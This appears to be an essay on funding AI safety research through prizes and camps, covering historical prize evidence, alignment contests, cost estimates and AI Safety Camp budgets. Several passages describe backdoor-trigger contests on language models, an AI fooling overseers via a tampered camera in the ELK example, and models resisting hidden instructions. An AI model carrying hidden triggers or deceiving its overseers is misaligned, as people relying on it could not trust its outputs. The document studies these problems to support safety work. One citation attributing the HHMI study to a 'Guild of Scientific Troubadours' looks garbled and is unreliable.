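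The DARPA Grand Challenge is a more encouraging case. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless car that could finish a 142-mile desert course, but no car finished. DARPA doubled the prize, and in 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car won. Leading members of the competing teams later founded Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo.

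The test was easy to judge, and DARPA paid no prize money when the first attempt failed. But nobody knows how quickly driverless cars would have improved without the contest. Google might have hired some of the same people anyway.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a stated standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified, and the programme had reportedly immunised more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. The commitment's contribution to these results depends on how soon manufacturers would have supplied those countries without it.

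The seller earns the subsidy only if someone wants the product, so a device that passes a test but is useless in practice earns its seller little. Pneumococcal vaccines already cost $50 to $100 a dose in rich countries, and the commitment helped to bring the price in poor countries down to $2 or $3. The commitment is therefore better evidence that pull funding can expand the supply of a known product than that it can produce a new idea. Most AI safety research has no product that anyone buys by the unit, although the chip device would come close.

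### A century of prizes for farm machines

Famous contests are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. Brunt and colleagues avoided this bias by collecting records for the full series of farm machinery prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave between 1839 and 1939. The records cover 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The Society announced most prizes a year in advance, and its engineers tested the machines, for example by cutting crops on a working farm.

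The judges could also refuse to pay. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a machine that bound cut corn into sheaves, because none of the entries worked well enough. They awarded it a year later to an improved machine by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick. A rule that promises money to the best entry would have made the Society reward a poor machine.

On average, the prize money covered only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and in 1848 the makers complained that even winners didn't recover their costs. Makers entered largely because a prize was good advertising.

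Doubling the total prize money for a type of machine was associated with about 7 per cent more entrants, and offering one more medal with 12 per cent more. Doubling the number of cash prizes at the same average value was associated with 23 per cent more entrants, but larger prizes were not associated with more entrants. This suggests that a funder who wants more entrants should divide the prize money among several awards.

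The effect on invention itself is less certain. Brunt and colleagues counted British patents for each type of machine and found no clear effect of prizes over the whole century. They did find one between 1856 and 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. Those years are a fairer test because the schedule kept the Society from choosing areas where invention was already speeding up.

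In that period, each additional medal was associated with 8 per cent more patents, and with 18 per cent more patents that owners later paid £50 to renew, a rough sign of quality. Doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1 per cent more patents. The inventors also had longer to prepare, which may explain why the prizes seemed to work better.

These results come from 17 years out of a hundred. The estimates for medals also lose statistical significance when the calculation includes the prize money offered alongside them. Some inventors may have delayed their patents to fit the schedule, which would make the effect look larger than it was. The study is reasonable evidence that prizes can attract entrants, but much weaker evidence that they increase invention.

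Prizes might also just move inventors from one topic to another. In 2011 Brunt and colleagues concluded that such switching could not explain the rise in patents. But in the version they published a year later, *Inducement prizes and innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) say that switching explains part of it. Switching is a problem for a government that wants more invention overall, but an AI safety funder may want people to switch if they would otherwise do less useful work.

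Judging was expensive. The trials cost £2,000 a year by an 1878 estimate, while the Society's cash awards averaged only about £150 a show (in 1871 prices). The periods don't match exactly, but the trials probably cost more than ten times as much as the cash awards. This expense was a major reason the Society later held fewer competitions. A funder who budgets only for the prize money could badly underestimate what a contest will cost.

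*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, is less favourable to prizes. Inventors with something valuable to sell usually took out a patent and ignored the prizes, so the Society tended to miss the most marketable inventions. AI safety researchers rarely rely on patents, but a contest may similarly struggle to attract people whom AI companies already pay well for the same skills.

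### How many people should enter?

Adding entrants to a contest increases the number of attempts, but it also lowers each entrant's chance of winning and gives them less reason to work hard. Because of this second effect, economists have often advised organisers to limit entry, and in some models the ideal number of entrants is two. But a larger field can still be more likely to produce an excellent solution. If each of five people has a 10 per cent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. With 20 people it is 88 per cent. If the larger field discourages everyone so much that each person's chance falls to 5 per cent, the group's chance is still 64 per cent.

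Boudreau and colleagues measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve short puzzles. Their data cover 9,661 contests on 645 problems between 2001 and 2007. TopCoder divided entrants into groups, nearly all of 15 to 20 people, and gave them 75 minutes to solve three problems. Group sizes differed mostly by accident, because some people signed up and didn't appear. Comparing groups with the same problem and similar skills therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the effect of adding one rival.

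Each additional rival lowered the average score by about five points, from an average of 283. The best score hardly changed overall, but it fell by about 5.5 points with each additional rival when a problem needed one kind of knowledge and rose by about 2.2 points when it needed several kinds.

In one of the simpler problems, people had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82 per cent of the submitted answers were correct. A harder one, about basketball tactics, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. Going from 15 to 20 entrants would lower the best score by about 27 points on simpler problems and raise it by about 11 points on harder ones.

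A larger field may affect the most skilled entrants differently from the rest. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 people in 755 programming contests with random assignment (*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*). Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers the explanation that a larger field is likely to contain a stronger runner-up, so the leading experts have to work harder to win.

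A funder should therefore open a contest widely when nobody knows how to approach the problem, and limit entry when the method is fairly standard. But TopCoder's entrants risked only 75 minutes of work. An additional rival might discourage people much more if entering meant six months of unpaid research. Only about a third of the contests offered cash, and additional rivals had a similar effect in the rest, so entrants cared about more than money.

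### Paying for people, with room to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, and within four years he had strong evidence that it could work. The reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for work that grew out of the third project.

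Azoulay and colleagues tell this story to introduce a comparison of two kinds of research funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large nonprofit, funds scientists on much looser terms than the NIH.

| | HHMI | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it funds | A person, who can change projects | A specified project |
| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three to five years |
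| Evidence for renewal | Five best papers and a short plan | A long record of achievements |
| If the funder doesn't renew | Two more years of reduced support | Funding ends |

A model by Gustavo Manso, one of the study's three economists, predicts that terms like HHMI's encourage breakthroughs. In the model, people try new methods when they keep their funding after early failure and are rewarded for later success. HHMI scientists published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, so a review of only five papers rewards their best work much more than their total output.

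According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the economists tracked the work of 73 scientists whom HHMI began funding between 1993 and 1995, following it through 2006. They compared these scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that HHMI funding led to 39 per cent more papers overall and 96 per cent more papers among the most-cited 1 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. We would expect people who take larger risks to have more hits and more flops. If a few breakthroughs account for most of the value of research, the extra hits are worth the extra flops.

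HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, however, and it may have spotted promise that the comparison did not account for. Its scientists may also have had more money, and other researchers may have cited them more because of HHMI's prestige. Azoulay and colleagues try to separate these explanations from the effect of the funding terms, but can't do so fully. Their estimates also measure output per scientist rather than per dollar.

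The study shows that a grant can have some of the same drawbacks as a prize if it is short and depends on fixed results. It doesn't compare grants with prizes, because both funders pay before the work is done. The HHMI scientists had also proved themselves already, whereas an AI safety fellowship that lasts a few months selects people with much shorter records and gives them much less time to recover from a failed project.

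### Does paying later make a prize cheaper?

Delaney argues that prizes may suit the new AI philanthropists because their money can grow before they have to pay. If returns are very high, Delaney writes, this could easily more than double the value of their money. At 15 per cent a year, $10 million becomes:

$10 million × 1.15⁵ = $20.1 million after five years

A funder could therefore spend $10 million on grants today or promise a prize of about $20 million in five years. But a reader of Delaney's essay made the good objection that entrants also prefer money now. If they could earn the same return as the funder, $20.1 million in five years would be worth $10 million to them today, and the funder would gain nothing by paying later.

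The size of the gain depends on the difference between the two rates. If the funder earns r a year, entrants discount later money at d a year, and the funder pays after T years, the value of the money to entrants changes by a factor of ((1 + r) / (1 + d))ᵀ. Ignoring the risk of losing, the promised $20.1 million would be worth:

| Entrants' yearly discount rate | Value to them today |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $15.8 million |
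| 15 per cent | $10 million |
| 30 per cent | $5.4 million |

A rich company might discount future payments at 5 per cent a year. A researcher who has to live on savings or a credit card could easily discount them at 30 per cent, and would need a prize of about $37 million to match $10 million now. Delayed payment therefore works much better for companies than for independent researchers.

The 15 per cent return is also far from certain. If the money is in AI company shares, their price could halve in the year the prize is due. Entrants won't work for years unless they believe the funder will pay, so Delaney recommends a reputable fund with very little risk of bankruptcy. But safer investments usually earn less. At 4 per cent, $10 million grows to only $12.2 million in five years.

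A prize doesn't have to delay the research, since entrants can start as soon as the funder announces it and be paid later. Investing the money and making grants five years later would bring the funder the same returns, but the research would have to wait for the grants. If researchers can't afford to wait for payment, though, a prize may delay the research too.

At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20 per cent a year, research that arrives five years late is worth only 40 per cent as much. Twice as much research would therefore be worth about 80 per cent of what $10 million would have bought today. It would be worth more than today's research if it arrived less than about 3.8 years late, or about 2.7 years late at a 30 per cent discount rate.

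Delaney also suggests that advanced AI systems could judge the entries later, which would save scarce experts' time now. This could help with results that are slow for people to check but can be judged by a clear standard. It is less convincing for open-ended alignment research, because an AI system that could judge such research reliably might also be able to do much of it. Entrants would also have to start work without knowing how the future judge will rank them.

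## What have AI safety prizes produced for the money?

AI safety has had contests since 2017, but nobody has studied them as carefully as economists have studied prizes for farm machines. Most of the evidence comes from the organisers' announcements, which give the number of entries, the winners and the sums paid. It is harder to trace what became of the winning work.

### The AI Alignment Prize

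Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded. Anyone could enter technical, philosophical or strategic writing about alignment, including blog posts. The three received more than 40 entries in the first round and raised the awards from a planned $5,000 to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). The prize ran for three more rounds.

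| Round | Dates | Entries | Awards | Money paid | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | | 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $606 |

The LessWrong summary *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total prize money as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000 and match the organisers' announcements.

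The money per entry rose fivefold as people stopped entering. In the discussion of *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019), a reader argued that better odds of winning should attract more people, and one of the organisers replied that prestige was a stronger incentive than money. A contest with fewer entries has less prestige, so even fewer people enter the next one.

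The exact size of the fall is uncertain because Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted 12 participants, rather than entries, in the third round and then limited each person to one entry in the fourth. But the organisers noticed the fall and made the fourth round more than twice as long, and participation still didn't recover.

Money doesn't seem to have been the main problem. One organiser still thought the prize was a good use of it, and said the main burden was the time it took. He guessed that ten times the money would attract mostly bad entries, and said it was no fun to run a project that wasn't growing.

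Some readers thought the results had discouraged newcomers, because the winning work was so polished and many winners were already in the field. Another thought prizes would have to run regularly for more than a year before good researchers planned their work around them. The farm machinery prizes fit this view, since they seemed to work best when the Society rotated them on a fixed schedule.

Mowshowitz said he would write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one later asked whether he had published the piece, after failing to find it.

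Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner won or shared eight of the 17 awards, worth $38,000 of the $60,000. Garrabrant and Kosoy already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit. Turner was a student who developed his first winning idea in his spare time. First prize in the second round went to a 67-page paper that was already under way (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*), and the choice started an argument about what prizes should reward.

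Garrabrant's winning post from the first round had the clearest effect on later work. It describes ways a measure can stop being useful once someone tries to maximise it. He said the post had been about a fifth finished in his drafts for months, and that completing it for the prize got him writing in public. A reader then worked with him to turn part of it into a formal paper. That looks like good value for $5,000, although his employer had presumably paid for some of the thinking behind the post.

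### Proposals, datasets and essays

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group Christiano had founded, ran a contest on a much narrower problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The goal is to train an AI system to answer truthfully when it knows the answer and people can't check. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. If people train the system by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to give the answer they would infer from the camera, even if the diamond is gone.

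ARC judged proposals against known counterexamples because nobody knew what a solution would look like. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists counterexamples that defeat the known training methods. A proposal earned $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it. It could earn $50,000 if ARC had not already considered the idea and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to break it. ARC made the final decision, but entrants could test their proposals against the list before submitting.

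ARC paid $70,000 to eight people from an early batch of 30 proposals. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The total was $274,000, more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize paid over all its rounds. No proposal earned the top prize of $50,000.

ARC later published a paper on a mathematical problem that it called central to its approach to ELK. The paper shows that ARC kept working on ELK but is not evidence that a contest entry helped. The contest failed as a way to buy a solution, although its main purpose was to find people to hire.

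Later work has made more use of the Inverse Scaling Prize. Language models usually do better at tasks as they get larger, but this contest offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. Each entry consisted of at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes two checks on the entries. The organisers ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't tailor questions to the quirks of the models they had seen. They also had people answer a sample of the questions, because wrong answers marked as correct would almost certainly make larger models look worse.

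In one winning task, the model must copy a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, and larger models more often correct the mistake. In another, the question redefines π as 462, and larger models are more likely to keep using the usual value.

The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000, or $250,000 in all. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and gave 11 third prizes, one more than planned. No entry met the standard for a larger prize, so they paid $55,000 in total. First-round entrants could use the reviewers' comments to improve their work for the second round.

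*Inverse Scaling* has ten authors besides the winning entrants, so staff time could easily have cost more than the prizes. Still, the contest produced public datasets and a peer-reviewed paper, and other researchers soon used the tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests on larger models, in which performance on six of the 11 tasks fell and then recovered as the models grew. When the prompt included one worked example, none of the tasks showed a steady decline.

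Larger models had therefore overcome many of the failures, which makes the winning tasks less alarming. But the reversals were a useful discovery, because they showed that trends in small models can mislead people about large ones. On one task the reversal went the other way, and models got better at resisting instructions hidden in a piece of text, then got worse as they grew larger. A company that had tested only the smaller models would have wrongly concluded that larger models resist such instructions better.

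Essay contests have produced less. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about AI. FTX went bankrupt that November, which shows that even a very large prize can go unpaid.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest in 2023 and received 135 submissions. Its two first prizes of $50,000 and two second prizes of $37,500 totalled $175,000. One first-prize essay argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another winning essay argued that AI systems were less than 1 per cent likely to become deceptive by default.

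Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters tried to persuade each other about existential risks. Open Philanthropy called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", so it judged them a stronger challenge than any of the 135 contest submissions. Unlike an essay, which someone can write in their free time, a forecasting tournament needs an organisation and a budget before anyone knows whether the results will be interesting.

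| Contest | Money offered | Entries | Money paid | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | At least $35,000 over four rounds | 99 | $60,000 | $606 |
| ELK | $5,000 to $50,000 per winning proposal | 197 | $274,000 | $1,390 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Up to $250,000 | 99 | $55,000 | $556 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | $37,500 or $50,000 for each of the top four essays | 135 | At least $175,000 | At least $1,300 |

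The Inverse Scaling Prize paid the least per entry and has the best evidence of later use. Four contests are too few to establish a pattern, but the type of submission probably explains part of the difference. Other researchers can run a dataset on a new model right away, whereas an essay is useful only if it changes someone's mind.

### Hidden triggers and other recent contests

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel launched a $50,000 contest to find hidden triggers in language models, the same general problem as in the Trojan Detection Challenge. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by saladino93, describes a small practice model and three large ones. The safety question is whether anyone could find a trigger that a malicious developer had planted.

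tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the results from Jane Street. About 15 people found the trigger in the practice model, which was the first 15 digits of π. Three people fully solved the first large model, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simple simulation played on a grid. Nobody fully solved the other two.

With current methods, entrants usually failed to find the trigger, even though they knew it existed and had a financial reason to look. But each large model had 671 billion parameters, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* points out that an ordinary user couldn't run a model that size. Entrants could query the models through Jane Street's own service, but a well-equipped laboratory might have done better.

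Besides the prize money, the organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to train the three large models, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that would add $50,000 to the cost, not counting staff time.

Judging was also not straightforward. The trigger in the practice model was broader than Jane Street intended, and a general mention of π often set it off. Entrants also found many strange behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, when tushard told the first large model that the year was 2025 and asked it to write a login check, the model compared passwords as plain text, which is insecure. It had used a safer method when the prompt didn't mention the year.

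This was a wrong answer in the contest, but an accidental change like that could matter as much as a planted one to a company deciding whether to use the model. A contest with a secret answer rewards people for finding what the organisers hid, which may not be the most important thing in the model.

Another entrant's account, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claims to solve all three large models, which contradicts the official results. The entrant began by searching online profiles and archives to work out who had built the models. This kind of search can help win a contest without improving anyone's ability to inspect an AI system. A funder who wants better methods should require winners to explain theirs, then test those methods on new models.

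The security company Vulcora ran a similar contest in 2026 with $51,200 in prize money. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes seven small models, one of which contains an undisclosed trigger. Before the launch, the company published a coded record of the answer, which would reveal any later change to the answer. This costs little and helps entrants trust the judging. But the contest also publicizes a danger from which Vulcora, as a security company, can profit.

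Contests can attract far more work than the organisers can easily review. Durner, who entered OpenAI's 2025 contest to find flaws in its gpt-oss model, reports that it drew more than 600 submissions and that jurors from leading AI companies volunteered their time. At an hour each, 600 submissions would take one person about 15 weeks to read full-time.

AI systems are making contest entries harder to judge. In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a machine-learning contest that was not about safety, and many people used AI agents to write and test their entries. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says the agents let more people take part and made experiments cheaper, but also complicated reviewing, scoring and giving credit. OpenAI was able to reproduce every submission on its main leaderboard because each was a program with a measurable score. A judge who receives 600 machine-written essays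 can't check them this way.

### How much research would a very large prize buy?

All these contests were small, so they can't show what $100 million would do. In 2022 Rethink Priorities made a rough estimate for a highly publicised alignment prize of up to $1 billion. A junior researcher spent about 16 hours on the estimate and warned that it probably contained mistakes.

The estimate starts from the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize for each. Someone had guessed that people had spent 1 million hours on one of them, known as P versus NP. The researcher multiplied this by seven and then guessed that an alignment prize would attract a fortieth as much work:

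1 million hours × 7 = 7 million hours

7 million hours ÷ 40 = 175,000 hours

$1 billion ÷ 175,000 hours ≈ $5,700 an hour

That is the median case. The researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to a more optimistic case, in which the prize attracts a quarter as much work as the Millennium problems.

| Case | Hours of research | Cost per hour, $1 billion purse | Cost per hour, $100 million purse |
|---|---|---|---|
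| Median | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| Optimistic | 1.75 million | $570 | $57 |

The figures in the last column hold only if the smaller purse would attract just as many hours. If it attracted only 80 per cent as many, the median cost would be about $710 an hour. The researcher estimated that all work on AI safety up to 2022 came to about 3.1 million hours, so the median case would add around 6 per cent to that total.

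The starting figure is very weak because it is based on the assumption that all seven mathematical problems attracted as much work as P versus NP. It also attributes all the hours to the prizes, though mathematicians would have worked on some of these problems without them. By the same reasoning, $7 million in prizes bought 7 million hours of work, or $1 an hour, which is hard to believe. Rethink Priorities reports a reviewer's objection that the Millennium problems have far more prestige among mathematicians than an alignment prize would. The researcher later agreed that existing AI contests would have been a better starting point.

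The ELK contest paid $1,390 per proposal, or about $70 an hour if we assume the average proposal took 20 hours. That is much less than $570, but on the same assumption the whole contest attracted fewer than 4,000 hours of work. Reaching 175,000 hours would take about 44 contests of that size, and many of the same people would probably enter them.

The estimate also divides the full prize by the hours, although the funder keeps the money if nobody solves the problem. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone wins the $100 million, the expected payment is $10 million, or $57 an hour in the median case. If running the contest cost $10 million, that would add another $57 an hour.

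But entrants can make the same calculation. If their time is worth $100 an hour, 175,000 hours are worth $17.5 million. They would break even on average only if the chance that someone wins the $100 million is at least 17.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the funder would get that many hours only if entrants were overconfident or had other reasons to take part. If neither were true, paying salaries would cost about the same and would let the funder choose who does the work.

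Hours may be the wrong measure. Rethink Priorities points out that $1 billion is a fair price for a solution worth that much, however long it took to find. This is the best argument for a very large prize, but someone first has to write down a problem whose solution would be worth that much. In the estimate, this is the main bottleneck, and one person consulted for it thought that at most five people were seriously comparing alignment research agendas.

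A poorly chosen problem could send hundreds of talented people in a useless direction or draw them into making AI systems more capable. A famous prize that nobody wins could also embarrass a young field. The researcher was only "mildly excited" about the idea, and only if someone carried it out especially well. Several $10 million contests, aimed at different groups such as mathematicians and machine-learning engineers, might be a safer start.

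### Which safety problems suit a prize?

The past contests suggest a rough order, from problems with a clear test to those that depend on a judge's opinion.

| Problem | How judges could check a solution | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a planted trigger | Compare it with a sealed answer | The method may not find triggers that developers plant in other ways |
| Finding tasks that AI systems fail | Run them on models the entrants haven't seen | Newer models may soon succeed |
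| Building a device that verifies how a data centre uses its chips | Test a prototype against cost and security requirements | Few teams can afford to build one |
| Catching harmful actions by an AI system | Measure how many a monitor catches on secret test cases | A real system might behave differently |
| Making image recognition resist deliberate deception | Measure accuracy under new attacks | Someone may invent a better attack later |
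| Explaining every part of a neural network | Use the explanation to predict what the network does | Nobody agrees on what counts as a full explanation |
| Proposing a way to elicit latent knowledge | Look for a counterexample | The result depends on how clever the judges are |
| Solving alignment, or improving AI policy | Ask a panel of experts | Entrants can't tell in advance what will satisfy the panel |

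The Future Fund's list of possible prizes included reverse-engineering "100%" of a network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition model from 2014. It isn't clear what an entrant would have to explain to reach 100%. A better rule might give entrants a set time to predict how the network will respond to new images, or how its answers will change if someone disables part of it. Entrants could then choose their own methods.

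The freedom to choose a method matters because methods in AI safety go out of fashion quickly. A five-year prize for improving one popular technique might pay for work that nobody wants by the time someone wins. A prize for a result, such as catching 95 per cent of harmful actions at a given cost, is less likely to go out of date.

Some people have suggested a prize of billions of dollars for solving alignment. To avoid paying for a false solution, the funder would award it only if a varied panel of five researchers all agreed that the solution worked. But a researcher outside the field, who had never met the panelists, would have to spend years on the problem with little idea of what they would accept.

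Rethink Priorities reports that, in the early experience of staff at the Center for AI Safety, many more people entered the Center's contests when the topic was already part of mainstream research. It may be better to hold a contest only after a well-cited paper has described the problem. This is another reason to doubt the high score for a contest on power aversion in the Center's models.

### Prizes as a way to find talent

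A contest can show its funder who is good at the work even if none of the entries is useful. Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the ELK contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". ARC worried that good candidates weren't applying because they overestimated how much experience they needed. The contest let them try the work without applying for a job.

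On this view, the $274,000 was mostly a recruitment expense. If it led ARC to two good researchers it would not have found otherwise, each cost $137,000 plus judging time. That could be worth paying for an exceptional researcher, but it would be far too much for someone who would have answered a job advertisement.

Companies outside the field use puzzles in the same way. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* says of an earlier puzzle that anyone who solved it had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm. OpenAI also wanted to find talented people through Parameter Golf and says it worked. These claims are plausible because a hard puzzle tests persistence and technical skill more directly than a CV does, though both companies have an interest in making their contests sound successful.

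AI agents may weaken this advantage. If an agent did most of the work on a winning entry, a recruiter can learn less from it about the person who submitted it. The recruiter could still learn something by interviewing the person about how they chose the approach and checked the results, but the interview would take some of the staff time that the contest was supposed to save.

Essay prizes are harder to defend. They can help funders find good writers, who are useful to policy organisations and magazines, but an elegant argument is weak evidence that someone can run experiments. Judges often disagree about which essays are best, and a large purse encourages people with little to say to submit something. A funder who mainly wants to find writers could offer modest awards and publish the best pieces.

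Small prizes can still encourage people to try. One reader of the AI Alignment Prize's first results wrote that the contest had got him to put real effort into alignment. He guessed this was because the prize had shown him that serious researchers wanted ideas from amateurs, and he didn't think the money was the reason.

By the end of the fourth round, one of the organisers had begun to doubt that a competition was the right way to help beginners. He wrote that they need "gradual rewards", whereas a contest offers them a small chance of one large reward. He thought paying people a flat sum for studying and mentoring might work better.

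## What do short research camps produce for the money?

Unlike a contest, a research camp gives nearly every participant a team, a deadline and some practice. AI Safety Camp has raised much of its money from the public, so outsiders can see its budgets and the results it claims.

### How AI Safety Camp works

AI Safety Camp runs online for three months. People with a project idea and some research experience apply to lead a project, and the organisers help those they accept turn the idea into a plan. The organisers then publish the plans and invite applications to join. Each lead picks a team from their project's applicants and directs the work. An events listing, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, gives 27 projects for the eleventh edition and an expected 10 hours of work a week.

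Marcel Mir joined the ninth AI Safety Camp just after finishing a law degree. His team worked on a simple technical method for AI companies to comply with a European rule on disclosing their training data, and he adapted it to EU law. The team later submitted the idea to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. In a comment on a fundraising page for the camp, Mir wrote that he was about to join a technology policy organisation in Brussels and that the camp had been his way into the field.

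The camp met in person until the pandemic moved its fourth edition online in 2020. In the 2022 edition, established mentors proposed the projects. Project leads now don't have to be well known, so the camp doesn't depend on a scarce supply of mentors. It grew from 32 team members in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth. The tenth, in early 2025, drew 405 applications for 32 projects.

### What the camp costs

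The organisers planned two versions of the tenth edition. The cheap one would have cost $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two organisers $7,000 a month for four months. It included no stipends, and the organisers would have helped the teams start and then left them alone. The full version would have cost $313,000, including $126,000 to pay three organisers for six months and $185,000 for stipends, at roughly $1,500 for each of 40 project leads and $1,000 for each of 120 team members.

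The actual cost fell in between. Remmelt Ellen, who helped launch the camp and still co-runs it, reported that it spent $189,000, including $110,000 on three organisers and $76,000 on stipends. If about 160 people took part, as the full budget assumed, the camp cost about $1,200 per person.

The camp is so cheap partly because its organisers accept low and unreliable pay. Some of its earlier grants came from FTX money, and after FTX collapsed, the organisers froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy administrators claimed it back. They also froze a year of salaries, and two of them ran the ninth edition as volunteers, though they later found money for back pay. A funder who wanted the camp to last would probably have to pay more than these budgets suggest.

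For its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp told donors what it would do at four levels of funding. The last column shows the extra money per extra project at each level.

| Money raised | What the organisers promised | Cost per extra project |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 projects, but no full camp | |
| $40,000 | A camp with 25 projects | $1,700 |
| $70,000 | A third organiser and 35 projects | $3,000 |
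| $300,000 | Stipends and 40 projects | $46,000 |

The marginal cost is very low until stipends begin. The final $230,000 would have supported more than 150 people, at about $1,500 each, but added only five projects. The organisers argue that stipends help people commit and spare them from taking side jobs. One project lead said his stipend had lowered his stress about money, while another saw "reasonable doubt" about whether stipends made sense.

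To match even $30,000 per new researcher, the stipends would have to produce almost eight researchers, or 5 per cent of the people supported, who would not have emerged from the same camp without them. This seems unlikely for the group as a whole, although a stipend could easily decide whether someone in a poor country can take part. The organisers already pay those people before other team members, which seems sensible.

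The donations on Ellen's Manifund page for the eleventh edition total about $45,000, enough for the basic camp. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also lists $200,000 for the camp, of which $110,000 was a promise to match other donations.

Ellen's funding appeal, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, set a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would match donations up to $90,000, so reaching the goal would have brought in $180,000. Donors gave $40,290 on Manifund, including a single donation of $40,000. A later appeal by AI Safety Camp put the unclaimed match at $50,000, so the fund had probably matched the $40,000 donation, bringing the total to about $80,000. The organisers had estimated basic running costs at up to $126,000.

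Matching makes a donation look more effective than it is. A donor who gives $1,000 brings AI Safety Camp $2,000, but the matching fund's $1,000 would probably have gone to another project it liked. The camp tells donors that the fund would otherwise have kept the money for a while and then spent it elsewhere.

### What the organisers claim

By the time it appealed for funding for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp counted 43 AI safety jobs among its alumni and 10 organisations they had founded. Its list of papers includes *Goal Misgeneralization*, about AI systems that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. Some alumni now hold senior positions. Two co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and several others have worked there.

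About 380 people had taken part in the nine editions up to that point, so there was roughly one listed job for every nine participants. The organisers list only the jobs they know about, so the true number may be higher. But they don't claim that all these people needed the camp to get hired. They also consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and have serious concerns about jobs at its competitors, although their list includes a few of both. A funder with different views would count different jobs as successes.

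The organisers also report that projects from the camp went on to receive $1.4 million in grants. These grants show that other funders saw promise in the work, but they also add to its cost. Two of the 11 projects received almost two-thirds of the money, and Ellen himself leads one of those two, which received $305,000.

Several alumni say the camp sped up their careers. JJ Hepburn, who later helped organise the next camp, estimates that he began full-time AI safety work at least 18 months earlier because of it. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became an organisation called AI Standards Lab, puts the gain at a year or more. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo, thinks that without the camp he would probably have started at least a year later and might never have started at all. An extra year or two of research is valuable, but worth much less than a whole career of it.

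### The $12,000 to $30,000 figure

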